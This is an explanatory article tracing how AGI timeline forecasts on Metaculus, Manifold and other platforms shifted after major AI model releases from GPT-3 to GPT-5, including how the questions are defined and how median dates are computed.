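# How forecasting platforms and prediction markets react to major AI releases

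## The AGI questions and the sites that host them

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets are websites where people estimate the probability or timing of future events, such as a candidate winning an election or the first crewed landing on Mars. Since 2016, some have also hosted questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Economists and policy researchers quote the forecast dates as a running estimate of how close AGI is, and these dates often change when an AI company releases a new model.

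Google announced PaLM, a large language model, on 4 April 2022. Eight days later, Leong (2022) reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that forecasters on the platform Metaculus now expected the first AGI in 2036, six years earlier than before. Leong attributed the change to recent research papers, and a reader suggested PaLM. Other readers were less sure. Dozens of new forecasters had joined the question within days, so the date could have moved because existing forecasters revised their views or because newcomers with shorter timelines arrived. Interpreting the change depends on how Metaculus combines many forecasts into one date and on what must happen for AGI to count as having arrived.

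### Aggregators and markets

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Forecasters on the site enter a probability for a yes-or-no question. For a date question, they spread probability over a range of dates and can leave some of it beyond the last date. The site then displays the community prediction, which Metaculus describes as the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Forecasters don't stake money. When the outcome is known, the site scores each forecaster and adds the score to their track record. This works well for questions that close in months, but when a question may stay open for decades, forecasters get their scores too late to learn much from them.

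In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a share that pays one dollar costs 30 cents, the price corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. A trader who believes the probability is 50% buys shares, which pushes the price up. The latest trade sets the price, so one confident trader with a large balance can shift it within minutes. A single Metaculus forecaster cannot do that, because Metaculus uses a median, which gives no extra weight to extreme or forceful views. The weakness of Metaculus is that an old forecast can still count after its author has stopped following the news.

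Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, use Metaculus data to sort model releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI. They expect Metaculus forecasts to adjust more slowly than financial prices because Metaculus is not a betting market. Traders may even act before a release. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points to a market on the week in which OpenAI would release GPT-5, where the price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the model came out.

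Manifold uses play money and lets any user open a market, so it hosts many AGI questions of uneven quality, some of them copied from Metaculus. The best known, *AGI When?*, has drawn more than a thousand traders. It resolves to the year when an AI can pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human in conversation, and it has no robotics requirement.

Polymarket and Kalshi both take real money. Polymarket's users trade with a cryptocurrency whose value follows the US dollar, while Kalshi's use ordinary dollars. Kalshi operates as an exchange under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator.

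### What has to happen

Small differences in definition can shift an AGI date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Metaculus lists tests that a system must pass instead of using general definitions like these.

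The Metaculus question that people usually mean by "the AGI forecast" is number 5121, on the date of the first general AI system. This is the strong AGI question. A Manifold copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, reproduces its terms. One unified system must do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files, and in which the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans;
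- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions and with suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from law to physics;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt.

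The system must be unified, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. It should be able, for instance, to talk about what it is doing while it builds the car. A public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers settles the question. Without either, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by vote. The question resolves to the day the public first learns of the system and its abilities, which may be well after the system exists.

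The weak AGI question, number 3479, has the same structure and easier tests. The explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists them, and the question describes them all as easy for a typical college-educated human. The system must:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual contest for chatbots;
- score 90% or more on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, multiple-choice items that turn on everyday knowledge about the world;
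- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The third question is older than both, and its forecast is a probability instead of a date. Anthony (2016), in *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, set a contest between a machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from leading research universities. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a copy with an earlier deadline, quotes the procedure. For two hours, three expert interviewers ask all four the same exam questions, chosen to favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet. The machine does not have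 to control a robot, play a video game or pass for a person. It succeeds if it outscores at least two of the three students.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which advises people on AI risk, argues in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the strong question's definition of AGI is both too strict and too lenient. It is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI could do remote office work or help with research long before it met the definition. It is also too lenient because it does not test work on long projects or original scientific insight, so a system might pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both criticisms seem right, so a change in the strong date is more direct evidence about the four tests than about AGI in the broader sense.

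### Open questions and changed wording

Metaculus was still taking forecasts on the weak question in late October 2025, on the human-level-by-2040 question in November 2025 and on the strong question in February 2026. The human-level question closes to new forecasts in 2035 and resolves in 2040.

The wording of the strong question has changed over time. Forecasts on it go back to August 2020, but researchers published the APPS programming exercises only in May 2021. The coding test in its present form must therefore have been added later. The earliest forecasters answered a somewhat different question, so a continuous chart from 2020 combines forecasts on both versions.

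The weak question has a different difficulty, because the Loebner contest stopped after 2019. Metaculus administrators can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" when events overturn one of its assumptions. They chose Ambiguous for a separate question about the medal itself, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*. The weak AGI question should avoid that outcome, because it requires only the type of test that would win the medal, not the medal itself. But somebody still has to judge what such a test would look like, and forecasters have to guess how strict that person will be.

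### Reading a median date

In late October 2025 Metaculus displayed the weak AGI date as 27 September 2027, followed in brackets by 9 April 2026 and May 2031. The first date is the median, and the bracketed dates are the quartiles. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by April 2026, a 50% chance by September 2027 and a 75% chance by May 2031. The lower quartile was about 18 months before the median, and the upper quartile was more than three and a half years after it. AGI forecasts usually have this lopsided shape, with a long tail of late dates. Manifold's copy of the strong question displays an "expected" year instead of a median. A long tail of late dates makes the expected year later than the median, so the two sites can show different years even when their users agree.

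The site takes a second median when it combines its forecasters' predictions. If five people give 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2060, the median is 2033, ignoring the extra weight on newer forecasts. If the most sceptical forecaster moves from 2060 to 2090, the median stays at 2033, while the average rises by six years. If the middle forecaster moves to 2031, the median moves to 2031. If the original five forecasts stay the same and two newcomers both say 2029, the median falls to 2030. The published date is then three years earlier even though nobody has changed their mind, which is what some of Leong's readers suspected in April 2022.

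### Why one release can move one question and leave another

The strong and weak questions both require every test on their list to be passed, so the probability that either question resolves by a given day cannot exceed the probability that its least likely test is passed by that day.

A forecaster might give these chances for the end of 2030: 99% for the knowledge test, 95% for coding, 60% for the two-hour conversation and 40% for the model car. The strong question requires all four, so its chance cannot be above 40%. If a better chatbot leads the forecaster to raise the conversation figure to 85%, and the four tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them rises from 23% to 32%. If the forecaster instead believes the model car test will be passed last in any case, the chance stays at 40%. The same chatbot could change the forecast a good deal on the human-level-by-2040 question,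 which depends entirely on exam answers.

People who bet on these questions do consider individual criteria. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader explained a bet on No by citing the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Neither depends much on whether the latest model writes better code. Few AI companies have a commercial reason to show off skill at Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, so the weak AGI question could stay open for some time after a system able to resolve it exists.

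Andrews and Farboodi found the same divergence in their data. At 13 of the 30 release dates they studied, from November 2022 to December 2025, the strong question's median moved later, which they count as bad news about the pace of progress. Even so, on average those releases looked like good news on the human-level-by-2040 question, but less good than those on the other 17 dates. That question's probability stood at 96% in November 2025, so a new release could raise it by at most four points.

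Forecasts depend on who is answering as well as on how the question is worded. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar, reports on a 2022 tournament with a question that falls between Metaculus's weak and strong AGI questions in difficulty. The question kept most of the strong version's tests but replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the end of October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI, so one would expect the tournament's forecasts to fall in the 2030s. Its experts said 2046. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, said 2060, which is 20 years later than the Metaculus median for the harder question.

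### Dates that do not add up

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, Leong (2023) noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the weak date was a little over two years away and the strong date about ten. A commenter, Christopher King, pointed to a third Metaculus forecast, for the time between weak AGI and superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. That forecast stood at 42.6 months. Forecasters thus seemed to expect strong AGI about eight years after weak AGI, but superintelligence, which would be much more powerful, only three and a half years after it. Another reader attributed the mismatch to the questions' different criteria. King replied that the criteria still implied that superintelligence would take at least as long to follow weak AGI as strong AGI would.

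King's point holds for any single course of events, provided that a superintelligence could pass the strong tests. It does not carry over to medians. Imagine three equally likely futures:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Superintelligence | Years from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2024 | 2033 | 2034 | 10 |
| Future B | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2 |
| Future C | 2035 | 2037 | 2038 | 3 |
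| Median | 2025 | 2033 | 2034 | 3 |

Each row is sensible, and the bottom row reproduces King's puzzle, with eight years between the weak and strong medians and a median wait of three years for superintelligence. So the forecasts of March 2023 did not strictly contradict each other. But it is hard to believe that forecasters had such a pattern in mind.

The more likely explanation is that different people answered the different questions and few of them compared the results. In late October 2025, the superintelligence question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), had 332 forecasters, while the weak AGI question had about 1,700. The mismatch remained, with superintelligence expected 32.6 months after weak AGI, and weak AGI expected in September 2027. A few months later, according to 80,000 Hours, the median for strong AGI was 2033, more than five years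 after the median for weak AGI.

Metaculus does not require forecasts on related questions to be consistent. Even when it groups mutually exclusive outcomes on one page, it does not make their probabilities add up to 100%. A forecaster can update one AGI question in response to a new model and leave an old forecast unchanged on another.

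## Metaculus from GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020 to 2023

People writing about Metaculus in these years often quoted "the AGI date" without naming the question, although the medians for the weak and strong AGI questions were usually more than ten years apart. Leong's post of 12 April 2022 gives 2036 for "the first AGI". A week later, Gaensbauer (2022) asked in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* which figures lay behind the growing alarm among people worried about AI. A reply on 20 April listed a median of 2032 for the weak question and 2045 for the strong one. Leong's 2036 must therefore have been the weak median, which was falling, and the older dates that Leong's readers quoted for comparison also come from the weak question.

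### GPT-3 and the drift to 2047

In early 2020 the weak question had about 20 forecasters and a median of 2050, according to *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article the AI news site The Decoder published after GPT-4's release. At the end of May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code from a short prompt. By August the weak median was 2032. Greg Colbourn, a reader of Leong's post, identified August as the low point of the series so far, and another reader found that the median was also 2032 in November.

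A drop of 18 years would be the largest in the question's history, and the timing fits GPT-3's release. But the drop is calculated from only two dated values, several months apart, and the first comes from so few forecasters that a handful of newcomers could have moved it by a decade.

The median date for weak AGI then moved later again. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recorded a median of 2036 in February 2021. The quartiles were 2029 and 2059, and forecasters gave a 10% chance that weak AGI would take more than a century. By October 2021 the median had reached 2047, according to Colbourn, 15 years later than it had been 14 months earlier.

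Colbourn wondered whether forecasters had done so because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. The research published in 2021 gave them little reason to. Gwern, a writer known for essays on scaling, later recalled that year as full of results showing that larger models trained with more computing power kept getting better. If Colbourn's guess is right, forecasters treated the lack of a famous new model as bad news and gave the papers little weight.

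The 15 years also make the change of mind look bigger than it was. In February 2021, a quarter of the probability lay between 2036 and 2059, or roughly one percentage point per year. If it was spread evenly, the chance of weak AGI by 2047 was 62%. Lowering that chance to 50%, a drop of about 12 percentage points, was enough to move the median 11 years, from 2036 to 2047.

### April 2022

Three results came out within nine days in the spring of 2022. On 29 March DeepMind introduced its language model Chinchilla in a paper arguing that developers could train better models with the same computing power. PaLM followed on 4 April, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which creates pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April.

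At first some observers thought Metaculus had hardly reacted. One user replied that the median on the weak AGI question had moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week. The median had moved to 2036 by 12 April and to 2033 by 18 April, when Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called the change the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a post on another blog, New Savanna, then tracked the page several times a day. The weak median was November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April, 14 June 2032 less than three hours later, and 6 February 2032 early the next morning. On 21 April it was 30 January 2032, and the rapid decline seems to have ended.

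The median for the strong question also moved earlier, probably by about 12 years in a few weeks. The Decoder gives it as mid-2057 "a year ago", and by 20 April 2022 it was 2045. The Decoder's article is undated, but it refers to Microsoft's work on GPT-4, which was published in late March 2023. It also gives the weak question's median a year earlier as October 2042. That median last had this value around the beginning of April 2022, so the 2057 figure probably dates from about the same time.

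In years, then, the two questions moved by similar amounts. In probability they did not. Gaensbauer's respondent also listed the quartiles, which were 2026 and 2044 for the weak question and 2032 and 2067 for the strong one. Spreading the probability evenly between the median and the upper quartile, as before, gives the following:

- The chance of weak AGI by October 2042 rose from 50% to about 72%.
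- The chance of strong AGI by mid-2057 rose from 50% to about 64%.

Forecasters changed their view of the weak tests much more, which makes sense because the three results were advances in language and images and had little to do with assembling a model car.

#### What people thought had caused it

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander named Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 as the likely causes, but the size of the response puzzled him. The expected wait for weak AGI had halved, from about 20 years to about ten, after three results. He doubted that they were more important than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and counted four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade. If the forecast kept moving at that rate, it would soon reach the present.

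Another possible explanation was a change of mood. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had published a despairing essay on the forum LessWrong, *MIRI Announces New Death With Dignity Strategy*. It contained little new about timelines, but it frightened many readers, and many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which members of a close group take one another's alarm as evidence. A reader of Leong's post suspected the same thing.

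The daily record fits a mixture of the two. The first four years of the drop came within days of the releases of PaLM and DALL-E 2, when the models were the obvious news. But the median fell another four years between 12 and 21 April, and nobody at the time linked that further drop to another release. By then the drop itself had become news, and the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. That many new forecasters could move the date quickly, whatever their reason for joining.

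### Did the drop begin in December 2021?

A later chart of the strong question seems to contradict this account. In a comment on Leong's March 2023 post, Gabe M plotted the question's median date over time. Gwern saw an upside-down V in the plot, with the date moving later throughout 2021 and then turning sharply earlier around December. That would be three or four months before Chinchilla, and Gwern could not think of anything important that had happened in December.

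Another commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to fix the turn to a month, since some dates forecast in early 2022 were later than those forecast in late 2021. In dsj's reading, the date had crept later, dropped steeply once in early 2022 and then stayed roughly flat. The difference matters because fitting a V, made of two joined straight lines, to a series with one sudden drop tends to place the corner before the drop, since the second line has to start falling early to get down in time. If the December turn did need a cause, dsj suggested chain-of-thought prompting, the discovery that language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, which was just starting to attract attention.

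Gabe M's own calculations show how much the result depends on the fitted shape. A single straight line through the whole series had the strong date moving 5.5 years earlier per calendar year, so that it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line through the values from 2022 onwards had it moving 16 years earlier per year and matching the current date on 31 October 2023. The question was still open after both dates.

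Judging by the dated values, December accounts for a small part of the decline at most. The weak median had already fallen from its high of 2047 in October 2021 to 2043 by the start of April 2022, so about four years of the decline came before PaLM and DALL-E 2, but nothing ties those years to December in particular. On the strong question, the one in Gabe M's chart, the median was still 2057 around the beginning of April if The Decoder's "a year ago" is accurate. In that case, any earlier decline would have started from a date later than 2057, and 12 years of the drop still came in April.

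### Gato

On 12 May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could hold a simple conversation, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it did none of these exceptionally well. Yet according to New Savanna, Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved from 30 January 2032 on 21 April to 9 January 2029 on 19 June, then slipped to 21 March 2029 on 3 July.

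David Johnston, a forecaster on the question, explained why such a modest system mattered in a comment on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, since the combination had no obvious research appeal. He was less doubtful that AI could pass the weak tests one by one. Gato handled both language and games, and Johnston moved his own date from 2034 to 2026. He was responding to the word "unified" in the question, and someone with a different definition of AGI could reasonably have ignored Gato.

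Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would give a saner answer if asked to predict its own future forecast. His complaint rests on the principle that someone who expects to be more confident next year should already be more confident now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be impossible to predict. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posted in the same discussion, agreed about Gato. He thought Metaculus should have moved earlier, because Gato combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never entered scored forecasts of his own, so nobody could check whether he had done better.

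A forecast of the forecast already existed. In July 2020 the site had opened Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which asked what AGI date the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The 81 participants had a median answer of May 2035, with quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040. The result was June 2030, earlier than the lower quartile. (The weak question was almost certainly the one that counted, because the strong median was still in the 2040s.)

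These forecasters did not foresee the revisions that Yudkowsky considered obvious, but they belonged to the community he was criticising. When the question closed on 26 April 2022, after most of that month's drop and before Gato, their median was about three years later than the weak date then displayed. Either they expected the drop to partly reverse, or many of them had not updated their old answers.

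By the autumn the change was large enough that other forecasters cited it as evidence. Hadshar's report on the 2022 tournament quotes a team that argued for earlier dates because the Metaculus median for AGI had dropped by 15 years "in recent months", to 2042. That implies a starting median of 2057, which agrees with The Decoder's figure for the strong question. The team attributed the drop to models including GPT-3, Google's chatbot LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The team also gave a probability of 60% on the question about human-level AI by 2040.

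### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and tens of millions of people used a capable language model for the first time in the following weeks. One might expect the biggest jump in Metaculus forecasts to have followed this release.

Hadshar records a weak median of 2028 on 31 October, a month before the release. On 9 December, nine days after the release, it was 30 October 2027, according to New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022). The October figure gives only the year, so the median moved between two and fourteen months earlier. The blogger was checking whether ChatGPT had "moved the needle" and concluded, "If so, not by much."

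Even that may overstate ChatGPT's effect. Between 3 July and 9 December, the weak median moved from March 2029 to October 2027, or a little over three months earlier per month. At that pace, it would have moved about four months earlier between 31 October and 9 December without any release.

The strong median was 2040 on 31 October. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, an undated forum discussion, gives the next value as 2038 and puts the weak median 11 years earlier, in 2027. The weak median was also 2027 on 9 December, so the discussion probably took place in the winter after ChatGPT came out. If so, the strong median had moved about two years earlier by then.

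Regular Metaculus forecasters had followed language models since GPT-3, so they probably learned less from ChatGPT about what the technology could do than the public did. Nine days is also a short time for forecasts to adjust. In April 2022, the median forecast for weakly general AI was still falling two weeks after the news.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Leong's rounded Metaculus figures from 24 March were roughly mid-2025 for weak AGI and about 2033 for strong AGI. At about the same time, The Decoder reported January 2026 and October 2031. Its weak AGI date is later than Leong's but its strong AGI date is earlier, so a general shift toward earlier or later forecasts between the two reports cannot explain the difference. Leong's rounding may explain part of it.

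The weak median was now about two years earlier than on 9 December, and the strong median was five or six years earlier than in the winter. Because dated values from February and early March are missing, these changes cover the whole period from early December, when forecasters also had time to try ChatGPT and see its competitors appear.

People disagreed about what news, if any, justified revising forecasts. One argument at the time was that anyone who had used GPT-3 in 2020 should have expected something like GPT-4 and had no reason to revise in March 2023. An anonymous commenter on Leong's post replied that most people couldn't tell real progress from hype until they could use the models themselves. IBM's Watson had also come with grand claims, and it had disappointed. On this view, the important event was public access, so the news was "just a few months old". The Decoder attributed the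 revised forecasts to recent advances, especially in language models.

Others thought the dates deserved little attention. In the discussion of Leong's post on a second forum, Guy Raveh called them no better than chance, and Vasco Grilo supplied scores from Metaculus's resolved yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. One year before resolution, the community prediction averaged 0.145 across all topics but 0.254 on questions about AI. Only 13 AI questions had been open long enough to count, too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the record is poor for forecasts made one year ahead, and the AGI questions cover much longer periods.

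### Before and after each release

The table shows the nearest available values on either side of each release, with the day or period of each value in brackets.

| Release | Question | Date before | Date after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Weak | 2050 (early 2020) | 2032 (August 2020) | The Decoder; Leong |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Strong | Question not yet open | No dated value | – |
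| Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, March and April 2022 | Weak | October 2042 (about the start of April) | 30 January 2032 (21 April) | The Decoder; New Savanna |
| Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, March and April 2022 | Strong | Mid-2057 (about the start of April) | 2045 (20 April) | The Decoder; Gaensbauer |
| Gato, 12 May 2022 | Weak | 30 January 2032 (21 April) | 9 January 2029 (19 June) | New Savanna |
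| Gato, 12 May 2022 | Strong | 2045 (20 April) | No value until 2042 (about autumn) | Gaensbauer; Hadshar |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Weak | 2028 (31 October) | 30 October 2027 (9 December) | Hadshar; New Savanna |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Strong | 2040 (31 October) | 2038 (undated, probably winter) | Hadshar; *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Weak | 30 October 2027 (9 December); no value from the weeks before release | About mid-2025 (24 March); January 2026 (undated) | New Savanna; Leong; The Decoder |
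| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Strong | 2038 (undated, probably winter); no value from the weeks before release | About 2033 (24 March); October 2031 (undated) | *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*; Leong; The Decoder |

Measured in years, the largest moves came before ChatGPT. The strong median fell by nearly 26 years in the twelve months to spring 2023, from mid-2057 to October 2031, and about 17 years of that drop came before the end of October 2022. The weak median fell by about 17 years over the same twelve months, with all but two or three years of the drop coming before the end of October. People who saw only the totals in spring 2023, when GPT-4 was in the news, could easily credit the newest models with a change that had mostly happened the previous spring.

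But the later moves look much bigger when measured as a share of the time remaining. On 9 December 2022 the forecast date for weak AGI was less than five years away, so no release could have repeated the ten-year drop of April 2022. That drop cut the forecast wait by about half, from 20 years to ten. Between December 2022 and late March 2023 the wait fell by about half again, from nearly five years to between two and three. For the strong question, the wait fell by about a third in April 2022 and by at least as much between the winter and late March 2023.

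By that measure, the forecast changed about as much over the months leading up to GPT-4 and just after it as it did in April 2022, and it changed little in ChatGPT's first nine days. Without the missing values from February and early March, it is unclear how much of the second halving came in the three months before GPT-4's release and how much in the ten days after.

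## Metaculus from reasoning models to late 2026

In March 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Metaculus forecasters expected weak AGI in mid-2025 or early 2026. By November 2024 they expected it in the autumn of 2027. In the second half of that month, the page for casens's question on superintelligence, which also displays related forecasts, showed a median forecast for weak AGI of 2 October 2027. Another question that links to casens's showed 19 September 2027 at about the same time, so a difference of two weeks means little here.

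Developers released many new models between March 2023 and November 2024, but the forecast date for weak AGI moved later by about as much time as had passed. Forecasters thought weak AGI was between two and three years away at the start of that period and nearly three years away at the end.

### o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 in December. Both are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to the right answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.

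Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) how belief in short timelines then spread quickly through the AI world. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, reached a huge audience. According to Wiblin, the excitement went somewhat beyond what people believed. Even the scenario's writers expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than one appears in their story.

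It is hard to tell whether Metaculus forecasters shared the excitement. For the weak question, the November 2024 median comes two months after o1 and a month before o3, and the next dated value is from late October 2025. For the strong question, Wiblin gives a median of July 2031 "at the start of 2025", which is after o3 but could be before or after R1.

Later accounts of 2025 use that starting value as their baseline, and the review by 80,000 Hours broadly supports it. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 as of January 2025, according to the review's summary table. Its text says that the dates by which they gave AGI a 25% and a 50% chance both moved later by two years in the year to February 2026, to 2029 and 2033, which puts the earlier median in 2031.

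A caption in the same review fits less well. It describes the Metaculus estimate as having fallen from 50 years to five in four years. The estimate was about 50 years in 2020, so the caption probably dates from the winter of 2024 or soon after, and five years from then would be around 2030. Because the figure is round and the caption calls it a mean, it isn't enough to reject the July 2031 median. But the median may have been earlier than July 2031 for part of the winter or spring, in which case the forecast later lengthened by more than the usual figure suggests.

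### The lengthening of 2025

By 29 January 2026, when Wiblin recorded his first account, the strong median had moved to November 2033. He calls this an extension of two and a half years, although the two dates are 28 months apart. The expected wait grew from about six and a half years to nearly eight. (Some of the change in the date reflects only the passing of a year without AGI.)

The February 2026 figures from 80,000 Hours agree with Wiblin's, but he works there and both sets come from the same Metaculus question, so the agreement confirms little more than that he read the number correctly. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, also reports that the Metaculus community's forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026, as did those of Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Of the people it tracked, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his forecast earlier during 2025.

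As in 2021, the change in probability was more modest than the change in years. At the start of 2025, forecasters gave strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by July 2031. A year later, they gave it about a 37% chance of arriving by that date, assuming the probability was spread evenly between their 25% date in 2029 and their median of November 2033.

Other Metaculus questions did not lengthen in the same way:

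- The weak median was 27 September 2027 in late October 2025, five days earlier than in November 2024.
- The expected time from weak AGI to superintelligence fell from 42.2 months to 32.6.
- The expected time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, rose from 19.7 months to 22.4.

The claim that "timelines got longer in 2025" is therefore fair only for the strong question. On the weak question, the forecast date did not change for eleven months, so the expected wait shortened by the same amount.

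#### Wiblin's explanation

Wiblin puts most weight on what people learned about reasoning models during 2025. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on such problems would also improve models at messier jobs, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but they saw little sign of it as the year went on. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this lack of improvement had ruled out one plausible route to very fast progress.

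Another worry was how much computing power further progress would need. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement to longer thinking time. Developers could raise that time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to raise it to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. More training also looked likely to need a lot of computing power. A model may write hundreds of pages on a hard problem and then receive feedback only on whether its final answer was right, not on which step went wrong. Wiblin cited an estimate by Toby Ord, a researcher who has analysed these computing demands, that such training might use computing power a millionth as efficiently as the older method of predicting the next word in human text.

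Some older doubts also became more prominent:

- Models impressed people in demonstrations but changed most workplaces little.
- They did not accumulate skill on the job as a new employee does.
- Faster coding might not speed up AI research much, because research involves other work and gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The writers of *AI 2027* had left this last effect out of their first model, and adding it moved their dates one to two years later.

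These are reasons for a gradual change of mind, and none of them depends on a particular release or on AI having progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. Wiblin mentions a study of predictions made at the start of 2025 by people with fairly short timelines. On average, they were about right on tests of AI ability but underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion a year for three leading companies when the true figure was about $30 billion. If Metaculus forecasters were similar, they moved their AGI dates later because they had come to think that the same test scores implied less about AGI.

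Wiblin was not very confident in his explanation. He pointed out that AI companies had run into diminishing returns before, and each time had found something else to scale up.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, in the middle of this period. Dated strong medians between early 2025 and late January 2026 are missing, so it is unknown how much of the 28-month lengthening came before the release, in the weeks after it, or later.

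Eleven weeks after GPT-5, the weak question's median was almost exactly where it had been before o3, so any lasting disappointment must have been small or have offset an earlier move toward sooner dates. An offset is quite possible, because both values date from times of pessimism about AI. In November 2024 Metaculus displayed a Business Insider headline that said "Those bold AGI predictions are suddenly looking stretched". In October 2025 it displayed one in which Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents would take a decade to work. Forecasters could have moved their dates earlier in the excitement after o3 and later again by the autumn, and these two values wouldn't show it.

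The public reception of GPT-5 is better documented than the forecasts. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend" but a massive flop in the public imagination. He relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from about 40 tests into one scale. Progress on the index was roughly steady from 2022 to 2024, then became two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived. GPT-5 fell in the middle of the faster trend.

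Both halves of Wiblin's description can be true, and a model that is on trend can still be a reason to lengthen a forecast. Someone who expected an acceleration learns from an ordinary result that it hasn't happened. Ryan Greenblatt reasoned this way in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If they were right, models might by August have been succeeding half the time at tasks in the testing organisation METR's software set that take a person eight hours. Progress was probably only a little faster than the historical rate, and Greenblatt now thought AGI before 2029 substantially less likely.

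The post's title suggests that GPT-5 caused the change. A commenter objected that the model was weak evidence, because OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, cut prices to put pressure on Anthropic, and avoid alarming the public while it developed something better. Greenblatt evidently replied on the Redwood Research blog (2025) that the update was not mostly from GPT-5, and that the release had only prompted a write-up of a year's worth of changes.

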